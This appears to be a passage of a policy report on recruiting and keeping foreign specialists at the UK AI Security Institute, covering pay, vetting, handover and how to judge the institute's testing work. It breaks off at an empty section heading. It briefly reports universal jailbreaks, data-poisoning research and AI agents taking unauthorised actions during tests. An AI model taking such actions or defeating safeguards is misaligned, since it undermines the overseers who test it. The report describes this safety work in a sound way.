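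Some risks do come with foreign ties, including pressure through relatives in the home country. Even an honest researcher may face this pressure, and an interview may not uncover it, especially if it begins after the appointment. An ally may also share intelligence only if people of certain nationalities don't see it, and the institute then has to choose between the intelligence and the recruit.

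These are good reasons to ask about nationality and family abroad, and to look harder when the answers raise a concern, but much weaker reasons to reject somebody on the answers alone. The Offensive Security Unit's partners may well assess each person carefully, but the advert doesn't explain how they decide. A candidate rejected at that stage would have little chance to correct a mistake, because the vetting appeal process is open to employees and contractors but not to applicants without a job offer.

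A fairer arrangement would require the partner to tell the institute which work a restriction covers and when it will be reviewed. The researcher born in Tehran might then be kept off one project about Iran but free to work on the rest.

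## Pay, terms and keeping people

A foreign specialist who meets every legal and security requirement may still turn the job down. The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff far above ordinary civil service rates, but much less than a leading AI company might. It therefore depends on people who want the work enough to take a pay cut, and some of them will not stay long.

### Salary bands and the technical allowance

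AISI pays each technical recruit a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". It tells applicants that the allowance is part of their salary and that they can spend it as they like. The posts fall outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology jobs because, AISI argues, they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised its top technical level at £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. The total was the same in September 2026, but the base had risen to £74,605 and the allowance had fallen to £70,395, according to *Misuse Red Team*, the institute's advert for people to attack models' safeguards.

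| Level | Total pay | Base in 2025 | Base in September 2026 | Allowance in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

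The base salaries probably rose in spring 2026. The AI Security Institute still advertised the old ones in April, but its advert for a *Research Engineer* in June listed the new ones. Total pay did not change, so a top-level recruit in 2026 earned no more than one in 2025, and less after inflation.

The allowance creates large pay differences between colleagues. In 2026 AISI offered £44,620 for a pay and reward lead, a non-technical post with no allowance. A level 4 researcher has a base salary only £2,735 higher but earns at least £85,000 in total. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert, *Director AISI*, gave a pay range of £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director on the minimum would earn £45,000 less than a level 7 researcher.

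The AI Security Institute can pay a few senior technical people more than £145,000. In *Research Director* (2025), it offered to consider higher pay for whoever led one of its research teams.

### What the pension is worth to someone who leaves

The government also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a civil service pension. For the top level, that was about £19,900 a year in 2025 (0.2897 × £68,770) and is about £21,600 on the 2026 base. The government pays no pension contribution on the allowance. If it did, the contribution for someone on £145,000 would be about £42,000.

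The £21,600 employer contribution goes into the pension scheme, so a candidate comparing job offers shouldn't treat it as extra pay. The usual civil service pension is a defined benefit scheme, which promises a retirement income based on salary and length of service. The employee doesn't own a pot of that size.

A British recruit who stays in the civil service for 30 years can build up a substantial pension, but an American who goes home after two years will have earned a small one, which she may not be able to draw for decades. It will be in pounds, and she may have to deal with two tax systems and find it hard to move the money into an American plan. Someone on a 24-month appointment should also check what happens if they leave early, since pension schemes often have a minimum period of service. The institute has advertised a range of pension options, so a recruit who expects to leave the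 country should ask whether another would suit them better.

### The Turing Institute, AI companies and the American centre

In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,465 for an offensive security researcher on a two-year contract. The top of that range is £13,535 below AISI's lowest technical salary. The Turing Institute pays more for some other posts, including two in its environment directorate at £78,004 to £89,633, though these were presumably more senior.

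Higher pay would do little to bring foreigners into the offensive security post, because its vetting requirement excludes most recent arrivals. Higher pay would matter more to British security researchers, who could apply to both institutes and would earn at least a quarter more at AISI.

AI companies can pay far more than either institute. Many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join, according to The New York Times. AISI's top technical salary is £145,000, which the newspaper put at about $195,000, so a package worth $2 million a year would be roughly ten times as much.

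That comparison is rough. The newspaper did not separate London from San Francisco, or say how much of each package was salary. The people who turned down such sums were presumably senior or in unusual demand, and a junior engineer at a company's London office would give up much less. To set its pay sensibly, the institute needs to know what other employers have offered its own candidates in each city. The pay and reward lead's duties include collecting such market evidence.

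Joining can cost much more for people who give up shares. Ian Hogarth sold shares in Anthropic after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, a 225-fold increase. A £10,000 holding sold at the lower value could in principle have grown to more than £2 million, although later share issues would have reduced that. Hogarth told The New York Times that his choice was "expensive" but right. An engineer paid partly in shares could face the same choice with less wealth to fall back on.

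The Associated Press reported a figure of $10 million a year for the American centre, which gives only a rough idea of what it can pay. That would pay about 50 people the equivalent of AISI's top technical salary, with nothing left for computing, offices or travel. The centre also competes with American companies, so American candidates can take the better-paid job without moving abroad.

AISI could probably afford to pay more. Paying 100 technical staff an extra £50,000 a year each would cost £5 million a year before employer taxes, about 8% of the institute's annual funding of £66 million. Civil service pay rules and fairness to other staff are more likely obstacles than the budget. HM Treasury did not mention pay when it announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026.

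A rise of £50,000 would barely affect the choice of someone with a $2 million offer, but it could well determine whether a mid-level engineer accepts a job if he has to rent a family home in London while his wife looks for work. Modest salaries may attract people who care about the job, which is one argument against paying more, but they also favour people who have savings or no children, and neither is a sign of skill or commitment.

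### What draws specialists besides pay

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said he joined because he thought that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI and that governments could help companies coordinate when market pressure pushed them to put speed before caution. He expected to achieve much more at the institute than on a company's safety team.

Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day. He was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall, which a company can't easily match with a higher salary.

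Irving began to influence policy within days of arriving, when officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in 2024. He recalled this in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote as he was preparing to leave.

Irving expected to set technical safety research aside when he left DeepMind, but he later called this "a bad take". He still thought some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the best models. But he came to believe companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of approaches, which leaves independent researchers plenty to do. This may reassure a specialist who fears that a government job means writing briefings rather than doing research.

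Early access to models is another attraction, but the AI Security Institute can't guarantee it. In September 2026 it was promising red team recruits access to several frontier models before release. On 22 September, while applications were still open, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The institute had reportedly been unable to test them beforehand (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It had tested another new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before release, so the promise had some basis. A candidate should still ask which models the team has tested in the past three months.

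Freedom to publish has limits too. The red team has published new methods of automated attack and research on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. But the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. This matters more to a specialist who plans to go home in two years, because employers there can't judge work they aren't allowed to read. Before accepting, the specialist should ask for at least one project likely to be publishable.

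Most of this evidence comes from people who took the job, and they are not a fair sample of those the institute approached. People who declined may have cared more about money or not wanted to live in London. All but one of the many people Irving asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice, but he chose whom to ask. His praise in 2026 is slightly stronger evidence because he was leaving, although he planned to stay on as an adviser and help recruit others.

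An institute can learn more by asking everyone who refuses an offer what their main reason was. If eight out of ten mention the move and two mention pay, it should spend its next £100,000 on relocation rather than allowances.

### What slows a hire

The expectation that a candidate in this field will start about a week after applying comes from the Civil Service Commission, which gave no source. A week is plausible for a candidate between jobs. Most people with a job have to give notice, whoever hires them, but a company can at least make its offer within days.

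AISI's own process has more steps. A red team candidate may go through an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. At one stage a week, that takes six weeks. Class approvals can let the institute skip an open competition, but it still has to wait for a foreign recruit's visa and nationality approvals.

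Some posts involve a longer wait because they require security clearance. The AI Security Institute advertised for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* in July 2026, and the appointment depended on Security Check (SC) clearance, which normally requires five years of UK residence. This rules out most new arrivals, however quickly the institute decides whom to hire.

A long gap before the first day isn't always the institute's fault. Irving says he moved from DeepMind in December 2023, but he did not officially start until April 2024. He spent the months between travelling with his family, wandering around London and working on a mathematical project.

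An institute can save time in hiring, as an invented case shows. An American engineer needs three weeks of interviews, six weeks for an alien's certificate and four weeks for a visa, and has to give eight weeks' notice. If these steps happen one after another, she starts after 21 weeks. If she resigns once she has the certificate, and the institute arranges the visa during her notice period, she starts after 17. If a general certificate already covers her kind of work, she can resign straight after the interviews and start after 11.

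She shouldn't resign before the certificate is settled just to save time, because she could end up with no job. The institute can make the wait easier by giving her a named contact and telling her which approvals are outstanding. Otherwise, a company that can make a firm offer quickly has a strong advantage.

### Why people leave and what might keep them

AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate, and its staff totals can't be used to calculate one. The total was around 250 in spring 2026 and approximately 200 in a June advert, but both are round numbers and may cover different groups, so they don't show that 50 people left.

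The institute's leaders were evidently concerned about keeping staff. In its advert for a pay and reward lead, AISI described this work as a top priority for the director and the chief technical officer. The recruit would work on the technical allowance and retention, and help develop "non-standard reward approaches". The advert does not show how many people had left, or whether they left over pay.

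Two senior people gave reasons other than pay for leaving or stepping back. Irving was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time posts because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Two cases can't show that pay is unimportant, especially since people seldom say they are leaving for money.

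Both kept a connection with the institute, Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair. A part-time role is a sensible offer to a specialist whose family is abroad. The institute can still draw on their judgement, although someone who advises from California for a few hours a month can't run a test.

Family ties can weigh more heavily on foreign staff because a visit home may take a week rather than an afternoon. AISI allows occasional remote work abroad, which helps with a short family emergency but not with a parent who needs years of care. An institute could help a recruit's partner find work before the family moves, because a specialist whose partner had to give up a career to come to London will probably leave sooner than one whose partner has a job they like.

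Fixed terms cause some departures that nobody wants. Someone on a 24-month appointment may start looking for another job in month 18, and may accept one before the institute has decided whether to keep them. The institute should therefore decide by about month 15, and tell the person at once if an extension needs outside approval.

Longer commitments alone don't solve the problem. The institute wanted its research director to stay for at least 12 months and expects its director to stay for three years, but the three-year expectation is not binding. A binding minimum wouldn't be much use either, because a researcher who wants to leave is unlikely to do her best work while she is required to stay.

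A specialist whose right to stay in the country depends on the institute's visa sponsorship can't resign as freely as a British colleague, and may put up with a bad manager or a pay freeze for longer. Turnover would then be low even though people were unhappy. AI companies can often sponsor visas too, so the specialists the institute most wants to keep may find it easiest to leave.

Visa dependence can also lead people to leave early. Someone whose visa and appointment both end in June has good reason to take a secure job elsewhere in January. A specialist who qualifies for a Global Talent visa, which isn't tied to one employer, can more safely wait for the institute's decision. Helping employees get this visa makes it easier for them to leave, but it also removes one reason for leaving early.

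### Handing over the work

Some specialists will certainly leave, so the handover should start when a specialist arrives. The simplest protection is a deputy who does the same work. The institute's misuse red team had two leads in September 2026, Eric Winsor and Xander Davies. The institute's director also shares its leadership equally with a chief research officer. If one co-leader leaves, the other still knows what the team was doing and why. The arrangement fails if both leave at once, for example to found a company together.

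Shared code also preserves part of a specialist's work. She may have a program on her own laptop that works only because she remembers which settings to change. If she moves it to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software, or to another system the whole team uses, a colleague can run it without her. The institute looks for red team recruits who can write "clean, documented research code", which makes this kind of handover much easier.

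Code doesn't show why the team made its decisions, so a written method should also record which attacks failed, why the team chose a particular pass mark and whom to call at the company when a test finds a serious fault. Failed attacks are easy to leave out because nobody publishes them, but without that record a successor may spend weeks repeating them.

The best way to check a handover is to have the deputy run a complete test alone while the specialist is still there. If she leaves at the end of June, her deputy could test a new model in April using only the shared code and the written method, and she would answer no questions until he had finished. If he needs three days to break a safeguard that she can break in six hours, they have two months to find out what she left out.

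Some of her skill will still leave with her. She may have noticed from the wording of a refusal that a model was about to comply, without being able to explain how she knew. Someone would probably have to work beside her for several months to learn that, so an institute with one expert and no deputy can't arrange for her to pass it on in her last fortnight.

Handing over a departing specialist's work takes time away from testing, and methods go out of date as models change. The team should therefore write full instructions only for tests it expects to repeat, and a page of notes for the rest. It can't count on phoning her later to fill the gaps, because if she joins an AI company, her former colleagues will no longer be able to discuss its competitors' unreleased models with her.

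## Judging the effect on research and security work

After a foreign specialist has spent a year or two at a national AI institute, somebody should assess whether the specialist has improved the institute's work. Answering this requires a sensible measure of good work and an estimate of what would have happened without the recruitment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough to judge some of its work, but nothing that separates out its foreign staff's contributions.

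### What to measure

Nobody can count the attacks an institute has prevented, so it has to judge its work by earlier results that probably improve safety: research that other experts respect, weaknesses that companies fix, tests that finish in time, and decisions that change because of its findings.

Peer review is the most familiar of these. In 2025, AISI published its first paper in *Science*, on how AI changes people's opinions. The study had more than 76,000 participants, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists it among the institute's main achievements. Publication in a leading journal is good evidence that the research was sound, but not that it made anyone safer.

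Counting papers is a poor way to judge work at an institute that keeps secrets. Suppose one researcher finds a serious hole in a model's safeguards against biological misuse, while another writes a survey of published work on such misuse. The first should report the hole to the company confidentially and publish nothing until it is fixed, and perhaps not even then. A count of papers would therefore rank the second researcher higher. The American testing centre stopped publishing its research altogether in 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so a count of its new papers would not indicate how many models it tested.

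Paper counts could also overstate what foreign recruits contribute. Recruits without security clearance mostly do work they can publish, while their cleared British colleagues may write reports that only a few officials can read. An institute can compare them more fairly by asking outside experts with clearance to score the methods in a sample of secret and public reports, with the authors' names removed.

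Counts of weaknesses are hard to compare because some weaknesses matter much more than others. Beaumont reported that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that an exercise with the company Grey Swan identified 62,000. One weakness that lets a novice get dangerous help from a widely used model could easily matter more than all the rest, so these counts don't show which exercise was more useful.

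The company's response to a report is more informative. The American centre once found an attack that defeated the security protections on OpenAI's systems about half the time, and OpenAI wrote that it fixed the problem within one business day. An institute can record how serious each weakness was, how long the company took to fix it and whether the fix withstood a second attempt. The British government already uses a similar measure for its own computer systems. Its monitoring service cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

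Even then, several organisations may deserve credit. NIST, the American standards agency, attributed improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic to research its own centre did in partnership with AISI. If the centre and AISI each counted every improvement, their combined total would be twice the true figure.

A test is in time if people get the result while they can still act on it, which for an unreleased model usually means before the launch. The institute therefore needs to record when it got access, when it reported and when the company released the model. Outsiders can't work out whether AISI's tests were in time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of January 2026, Narayan (2026) declined to say which companies had given the institute early access to their newest models. The minister refused again in March, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

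Parliament has also had difficulty questioning AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that almost two months after his committee requested a meeting, the institute had still not confirmed it.

Changed decisions are the most valuable outcome and the hardest to prove. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had seen many cases in which technical research shaped important policy choices, often out of public view. He was in a position to know, but outsiders can't check his account. An institute could collect better evidence by asking officials what they intend to do before they see a test result and again afterwards. For example, if a minister had already decided to write to businesses about hacking before seeing a result, the test supported that decision but didn't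 cause it.

Staff also can't be blamed for every finding that changes nothing, because better testers couldn't give AISI the legal power it lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, praised AISI's technical capacity in July 2026 but found that AISI relied on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

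### The UK institute's test record

Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's red team, is the clearest public example of a foreign specialist in a senior post there. The institute has a strong record in his field. In every system it has tested, it has found a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

Jailbreaking has become much harder, at least for some models. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. This improves security, and the institute's earlier reports to developers may have contributed to it. Counting jailbreaks per month would therefore be a misleading way to judge the red team, because the count can fall sharply when models become more secure.

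The AI Security Institute's best-known test is its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

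AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment.

Publishing within six days of the announcement was impressive, but the evaluation may have taken longer than that. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had been given access to Mythos before release, so the testers may have had a head start of days or weeks. Comparing the institute's speed with another's would require the date each received the model.

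The result came in time for ministers to cite it on 15 April in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which told business leaders that the threat was changing and that their response had to change with it. The letter is fairly strong evidence that AISI's finding had influence, since ministers used it to explain why they were writing. It does not show whether companies then improved their defences, which matters more.

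AISI's forecasts have done less well. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then well exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI can hardly be blamed for underestimating a technology that surprised its own makers, and it revised its figures quickly. Still, an evaluation of the institute should cover the accuracy of its forecasts, because ministers use them to plan.

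In April the institute warned that undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and promised harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it reported results from a harder network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute had spent five months building the network and that the Astra models solved it the first time it was used.

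The test was a success for the institute in one sense, because it separated the new generation of models from the old one and revealed abilities that AISI had not seen before. It could still rank the two successful models by cost and time. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. (The Jakarta Post reported just over five hours for the newer model, presumably its fastest run.) But a network that two models always defeat will be of little use for measuring the next one, and five months is a long time to spend on a replacement.

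The test also had two faults, which AISI disclosed. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended, and the institute had switched off some standard Windows protections for technical reasons. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, still thought the result serious enough to advise organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

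### Who or what deserves the credit

None of this shows that recruiting abroad caused the results. Davies leads a productive team, but he has also had a co-lead, colleagues, the institute's software and the cooperation of the companies whose models he attacks. In its account of the Mythos Preview evaluation, AISI doesn't say who carried it out, so foreign specialists may have designed the whole test or had no part in it.

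Over the same years, the institute also gained money, computing power, access to models and British staff, some of them from the intelligence agencies. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. AISI therefore obtained American expertise for that test without hiring anyone, which makes it even harder to say how much its own foreign staff added.

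The number of models tested isn't a useful measure of the recruits' effect either. AISI tested 16 in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and more than 30 in all by the end of 2025. The annual rate therefore seems to have stayed at roughly 15 despite heavy recruitment. This doesn't mean the recruits achieved nothing, because the later tests were far more demanding, and the count gives a few hours of questions to a chatbot the same weight as a simulated attack on a whole network.

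To measure what foreign staff contributed, one would need to know at least which staff were foreign, which tests they worked on and whom the institute would otherwise have hired. AISI has published no breakdown of its staff or results by nationality. Beaumont, then its director, described its experts as "drawn from around the world", which confirms that some were foreign.

A comparison with the United States would not show the effect of recruiting foreigners either. The American centre has tighter rules on hiring non-citizens and has achieved much less in public, but it also has a much smaller budget and has lacked a permanent leader for months, and either could explain the difference.

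Davies and other foreign specialists have probably improved the institute's work, because they do difficult jobs in teams that produce good results. The size of the improvement is unknown, and British recruits with similar experience might have achieved the same.

### The dispute over access to American models

In autumn 2026 the institute lost access to some important models. It kept the staff who knew how to test them, but their skill could not make up for the lost access.

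In June, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and cut off foreign users. Britain's AISI could still test Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

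Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before allies received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

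In August, AISI staff had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions during tests. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If he was right, Anthropic skipped pre-release tests at the institute with more capacity.

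Expertise may still help an institute get access to models in ordinary times. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, while AISI had tested it earlier. Companies presumably prefer to share a model with people who can tell them something useful about it. But AISI also had older agreements with the developers, so its expertise is only part of the explanation, and that expertise did not protect its access once the American government objected.

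The restrictions could also have affected individual recruits. According to Business Standard, the American government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a rule could in principle allow an American working at AISI in London to see a model but exclude their British colleagues, although nothing suggests that AISI divided its staff in this way.

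Access began to return in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the American government had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models. This was weak evidence of a restoration, because the only model he named came from Google, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Zero Energy results were much better evidence in OpenAI's case, since they included GPT-6.2 Astra, but they don't establish whether AISI received that model before its release. AISI planned to run the same test on other companies' models, but by early December it had announced no result for Mythos 5.1.

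The extent of the loss is still in dispute, and so is the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The company did not publicly explain, so it may have decided on its own or followed the American government's wishes. It released the model more than three weeks before Politico reported the request, but the request could have come before the release. The American official called prior review the policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

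It is also unclear how long the restored access will last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In November a committee of MPs listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce safety duties.

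Anyone judging AISI's recruitment should treat the autumn of 2026 separately. If the institute completed fewer pre-release tests that September than in June, comparing the two months would make its staff look less productive. AISI should record the tests it could not run because it had no model to test, so that nobody later assumes the team was too slow to finish them.

### Evidence from scientists who moved

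No study has examined AI institutes, so the best available evidence comes from studies of university scientists who moved or lost colleagues. These studies are more rigorous than anything published about AISI, but the scientists in them had rather different jobs from institute staff.

Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) studied a Chinese government scheme that recruits promising young researchers from overseas, in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* They compared the recruits, before and after the move, with similar scientists who stayed abroad. The recruits had been strong researchers but, as a group, not in the top category. After moving, they published roughly a quarter more papers than their overseas peers.

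The increase came mainly in papers that listed the recruit as last author, usually the head of the laboratory. Shi and colleagues found that the larger research teams and additional funding recruits received on arrival could explain the increase. A young scientist who might have waited years for a laboratory in the United States could run one in China straight away.

That lesson probably carries over to a testing institute. A specialist who leaves an AI company for a government post will do more if she gets engineers, computing power and unreleased models, and may do less than before if she doesn't. The one-quarter increase in papers doesn't carry over, because papers are a poor measure of security work. Most of the recruits were Chinese citizens returning home, so we can learn something from them about recruiting from abroad, but little about employing foreigners, who face nationality rules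 and vetting that a returning citizen may avoid.

A recruit may also improve colleagues' work. Waldinger (2012) tested this in *Peer Effects in Science* by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost several outstanding people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the work of the scientists who stayed. Waldinger followed the remaining physicists, chemists and mathematicians, using records from all German universities between 1925 and 1938.

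Waldinger found no evidence that scientists who stayed in the worst-hit departments published less, even when the colleagues they lost were exceptionally good. Their output should have fallen if good colleagues make one another more productive. The design is unusually convincing because the departments did not choose whom to lose. In an ordinary comparison, good scientists gather in good departments, so it is hard to tell whether they improve each other or were already good.

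In an earlier version of the study, circulated in 2009, Waldinger also found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Working with someone on the same problem seems to matter much more than working near them.

Staff who test AI models together are more like co-authors than like colleagues in a 1930s physics department, because they share code and one person's mistake can ruin another's result. An institute that puts a recruit in a team might therefore see larger effects on close colleagues than Waldinger found across departments. But the figures for co-authors measure the harm from suddenly losing a colleague, and gaining one may not bring an equal benefit. The study also leaves out the work that the dismissed scientists would have done themselves, which Germany lost entirely.

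Government evaluations of recruitment schemes tend to measure something simpler, such as the share of posts filled from abroad. In 2000, Canada created the Canada Research Chairs, a program of up to 2,000 university posts meant to attract and keep good researchers. A senior chair brought the university C$200,000 a year for seven years, and a junior one C$100,000 a year for five. The government's *Evaluation of the Canada Research Chairs Program* (2016) found that universities were filling a smaller share of the chairs from abroad than they once had.

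The value of a chair had not risen since 2000, and inflation had removed about a quarter of its buying power by 2016. AISI's offer to foreign specialists could become uncompetitive in the same way, since its top technical salary was the same in 2026 as in 2025. But a recruitment share shows only whether a scheme is bringing people in, not whether they did better work than the people who would otherwise have had the posts.

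### A worked evaluation with invented numbers

An institute could estimate the effect of its own foreign recruits with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in teams that received a recruit with the change in teams that did not. The change in teams without a recruit serves as an estimate of how the other teams would have changed anyway.

Suppose an institute has 12 testing teams. On 1 January 2028, four of them each gain a foreign specialist, four each gain a specialist from within the country, and four gain nobody. The table gives the average number of serious weaknesses per team that a developer confirmed and fixed in each half-year.

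| Teams that gained | First half of 2027 | Second half of 2027 | First half of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign recruit | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| A domestic recruit | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Nobody | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The director might report that teams with a foreign recruit went from 10 fixed weaknesses to 16, a gain of six. But the teams that gained nobody also improved, from eight to 11, perhaps because the institute bought more computing power. The difference-in-differences estimate removes that shared improvement:

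(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3

Half of the apparent gain has gone, and the remaining three may have little to do with recruiting abroad. The foreign specialist was also an extra pair of hands. Teams with a domestic recruit improved by five, so the better comparison for a decision about where to recruit is:

(16 − 10) − (13 − 8) = 1

By this estimate, hiring another specialist helped a good deal, and hiring that specialist from abroad led to only one more weakness being fixed every six months. Whether that justifies the visa, the relocation and the wait for clearance depends on how serious that weakness is.

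Even the estimate of one depends on the difference-in-differences assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the recruits. The table gives reason to doubt this. During 2027, before any recruits arrived, the teams that later received foreign specialists were already improving faster, by three compared with one for the other teams.

The director may have sent the foreign recruits to the teams with the most promising work. Or the recruits may have had several job offers and chosen teams that had just gained early access to a new model. In either case, the recruits joined teams that were already likely to do well, and the institute could mistake those teams' success for the effect of recruitment. If those teams would have improved by two more than the others even without the recruits, the estimated effect falls from three to one when compared with teams that gained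 nobody. Compared with teams that gained a domestic recruit, it falls from one to minus one, which would make recruiting abroad the worse choice.

But the teams may instead have been lucky in the second half of 2027, finding two easy weaknesses that they could not expect to find again. Without recruits, they would have fallen to everyone else's level of 11 in early 2028. The effect would then be five for foreign recruits and two for domestic recruits, an advantage of three for recruiting abroad. The table is therefore consistent with an advantage of anywhere from minus one to three, depending on why the teams differed beforehand.

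The effect is harder to judge when there are few teams to compare. In a group of four, one team that happens to find eight extra weaknesses raises the group's average by two. A foreign recruit who helps the other teams would raise their results too, which would make her own effect look smaller.

More half-years of data would show whether the early lead was luck or a lasting trend. The institute could also use visa delays, which it doesn't control. Suppose two teams each choose a foreign specialist in the same month, and one visa takes a month while the other takes seven. For six months, the institute can compare a team that has its recruit with a similar team that is still waiting. Since both teams wanted a foreign specialist and found one, the comparison avoids much of the selection problem. The institute would need many pairs, and the comparison would cover only the early months, when a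 newcomer is still learning the institute's methods and probably takes up some of her colleagues' time.

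## How expertise spreads when specialists move

A specialist who improves one institute's tests may also improve work elsewhere by teaching colleagues, releasing software or taking a job with another government. Economists call these wider benefits knowledge spillovers. AI institutes have good reason to want them, since a weakness in a model can endanger people in any country that uses it, but much of what their staff learn is secret.

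### How knowledge leaves an institute

| Channel | What other people gain | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training colleagues | Skills that are hard to write down | Narrows it, because some colleagues may not see or discuss the same material |
| Publishing | Methods and results that anyone can check | Closes it for unfixed weaknesses and dangerous science |
| Sharing test software | A working tool | Very little, if the institute keeps dangerous questions in separate files |
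| Moving to another employer | Judgement, working habits and contacts | Bars the leaver from passing on confidential facts, but not from using general skill |
| Returning home | The same, in a country that may have few such people | The same, and the leaver's duties to the first country continue |
| Working with former colleagues abroad | Quick answers and introductions | Closes it for unreleased models and classified work |

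Secrecy restricts publishing and remote collaboration most, because both involve giving specific facts to outsiders. It does much less to stop expertise from spreading when specialists change jobs. A biologist who has spent two years judging chatbots' answers can't tell her new employer which model failed, but the experience will still help her design better tests there.

Training can reach many people. Peter Wallich managed AI risk at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before he joined the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit. A course that he and a colleague developed at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. That is more people than AISI employs, although the figure doesn't measure how much the civil servants learned.

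A recent arrival in Britain could also teach such a course but, as Wallich told GovInsider, clearance rules can stop them from sharing that knowledge in classified settings.

### Geoffrey Irving's new organisation

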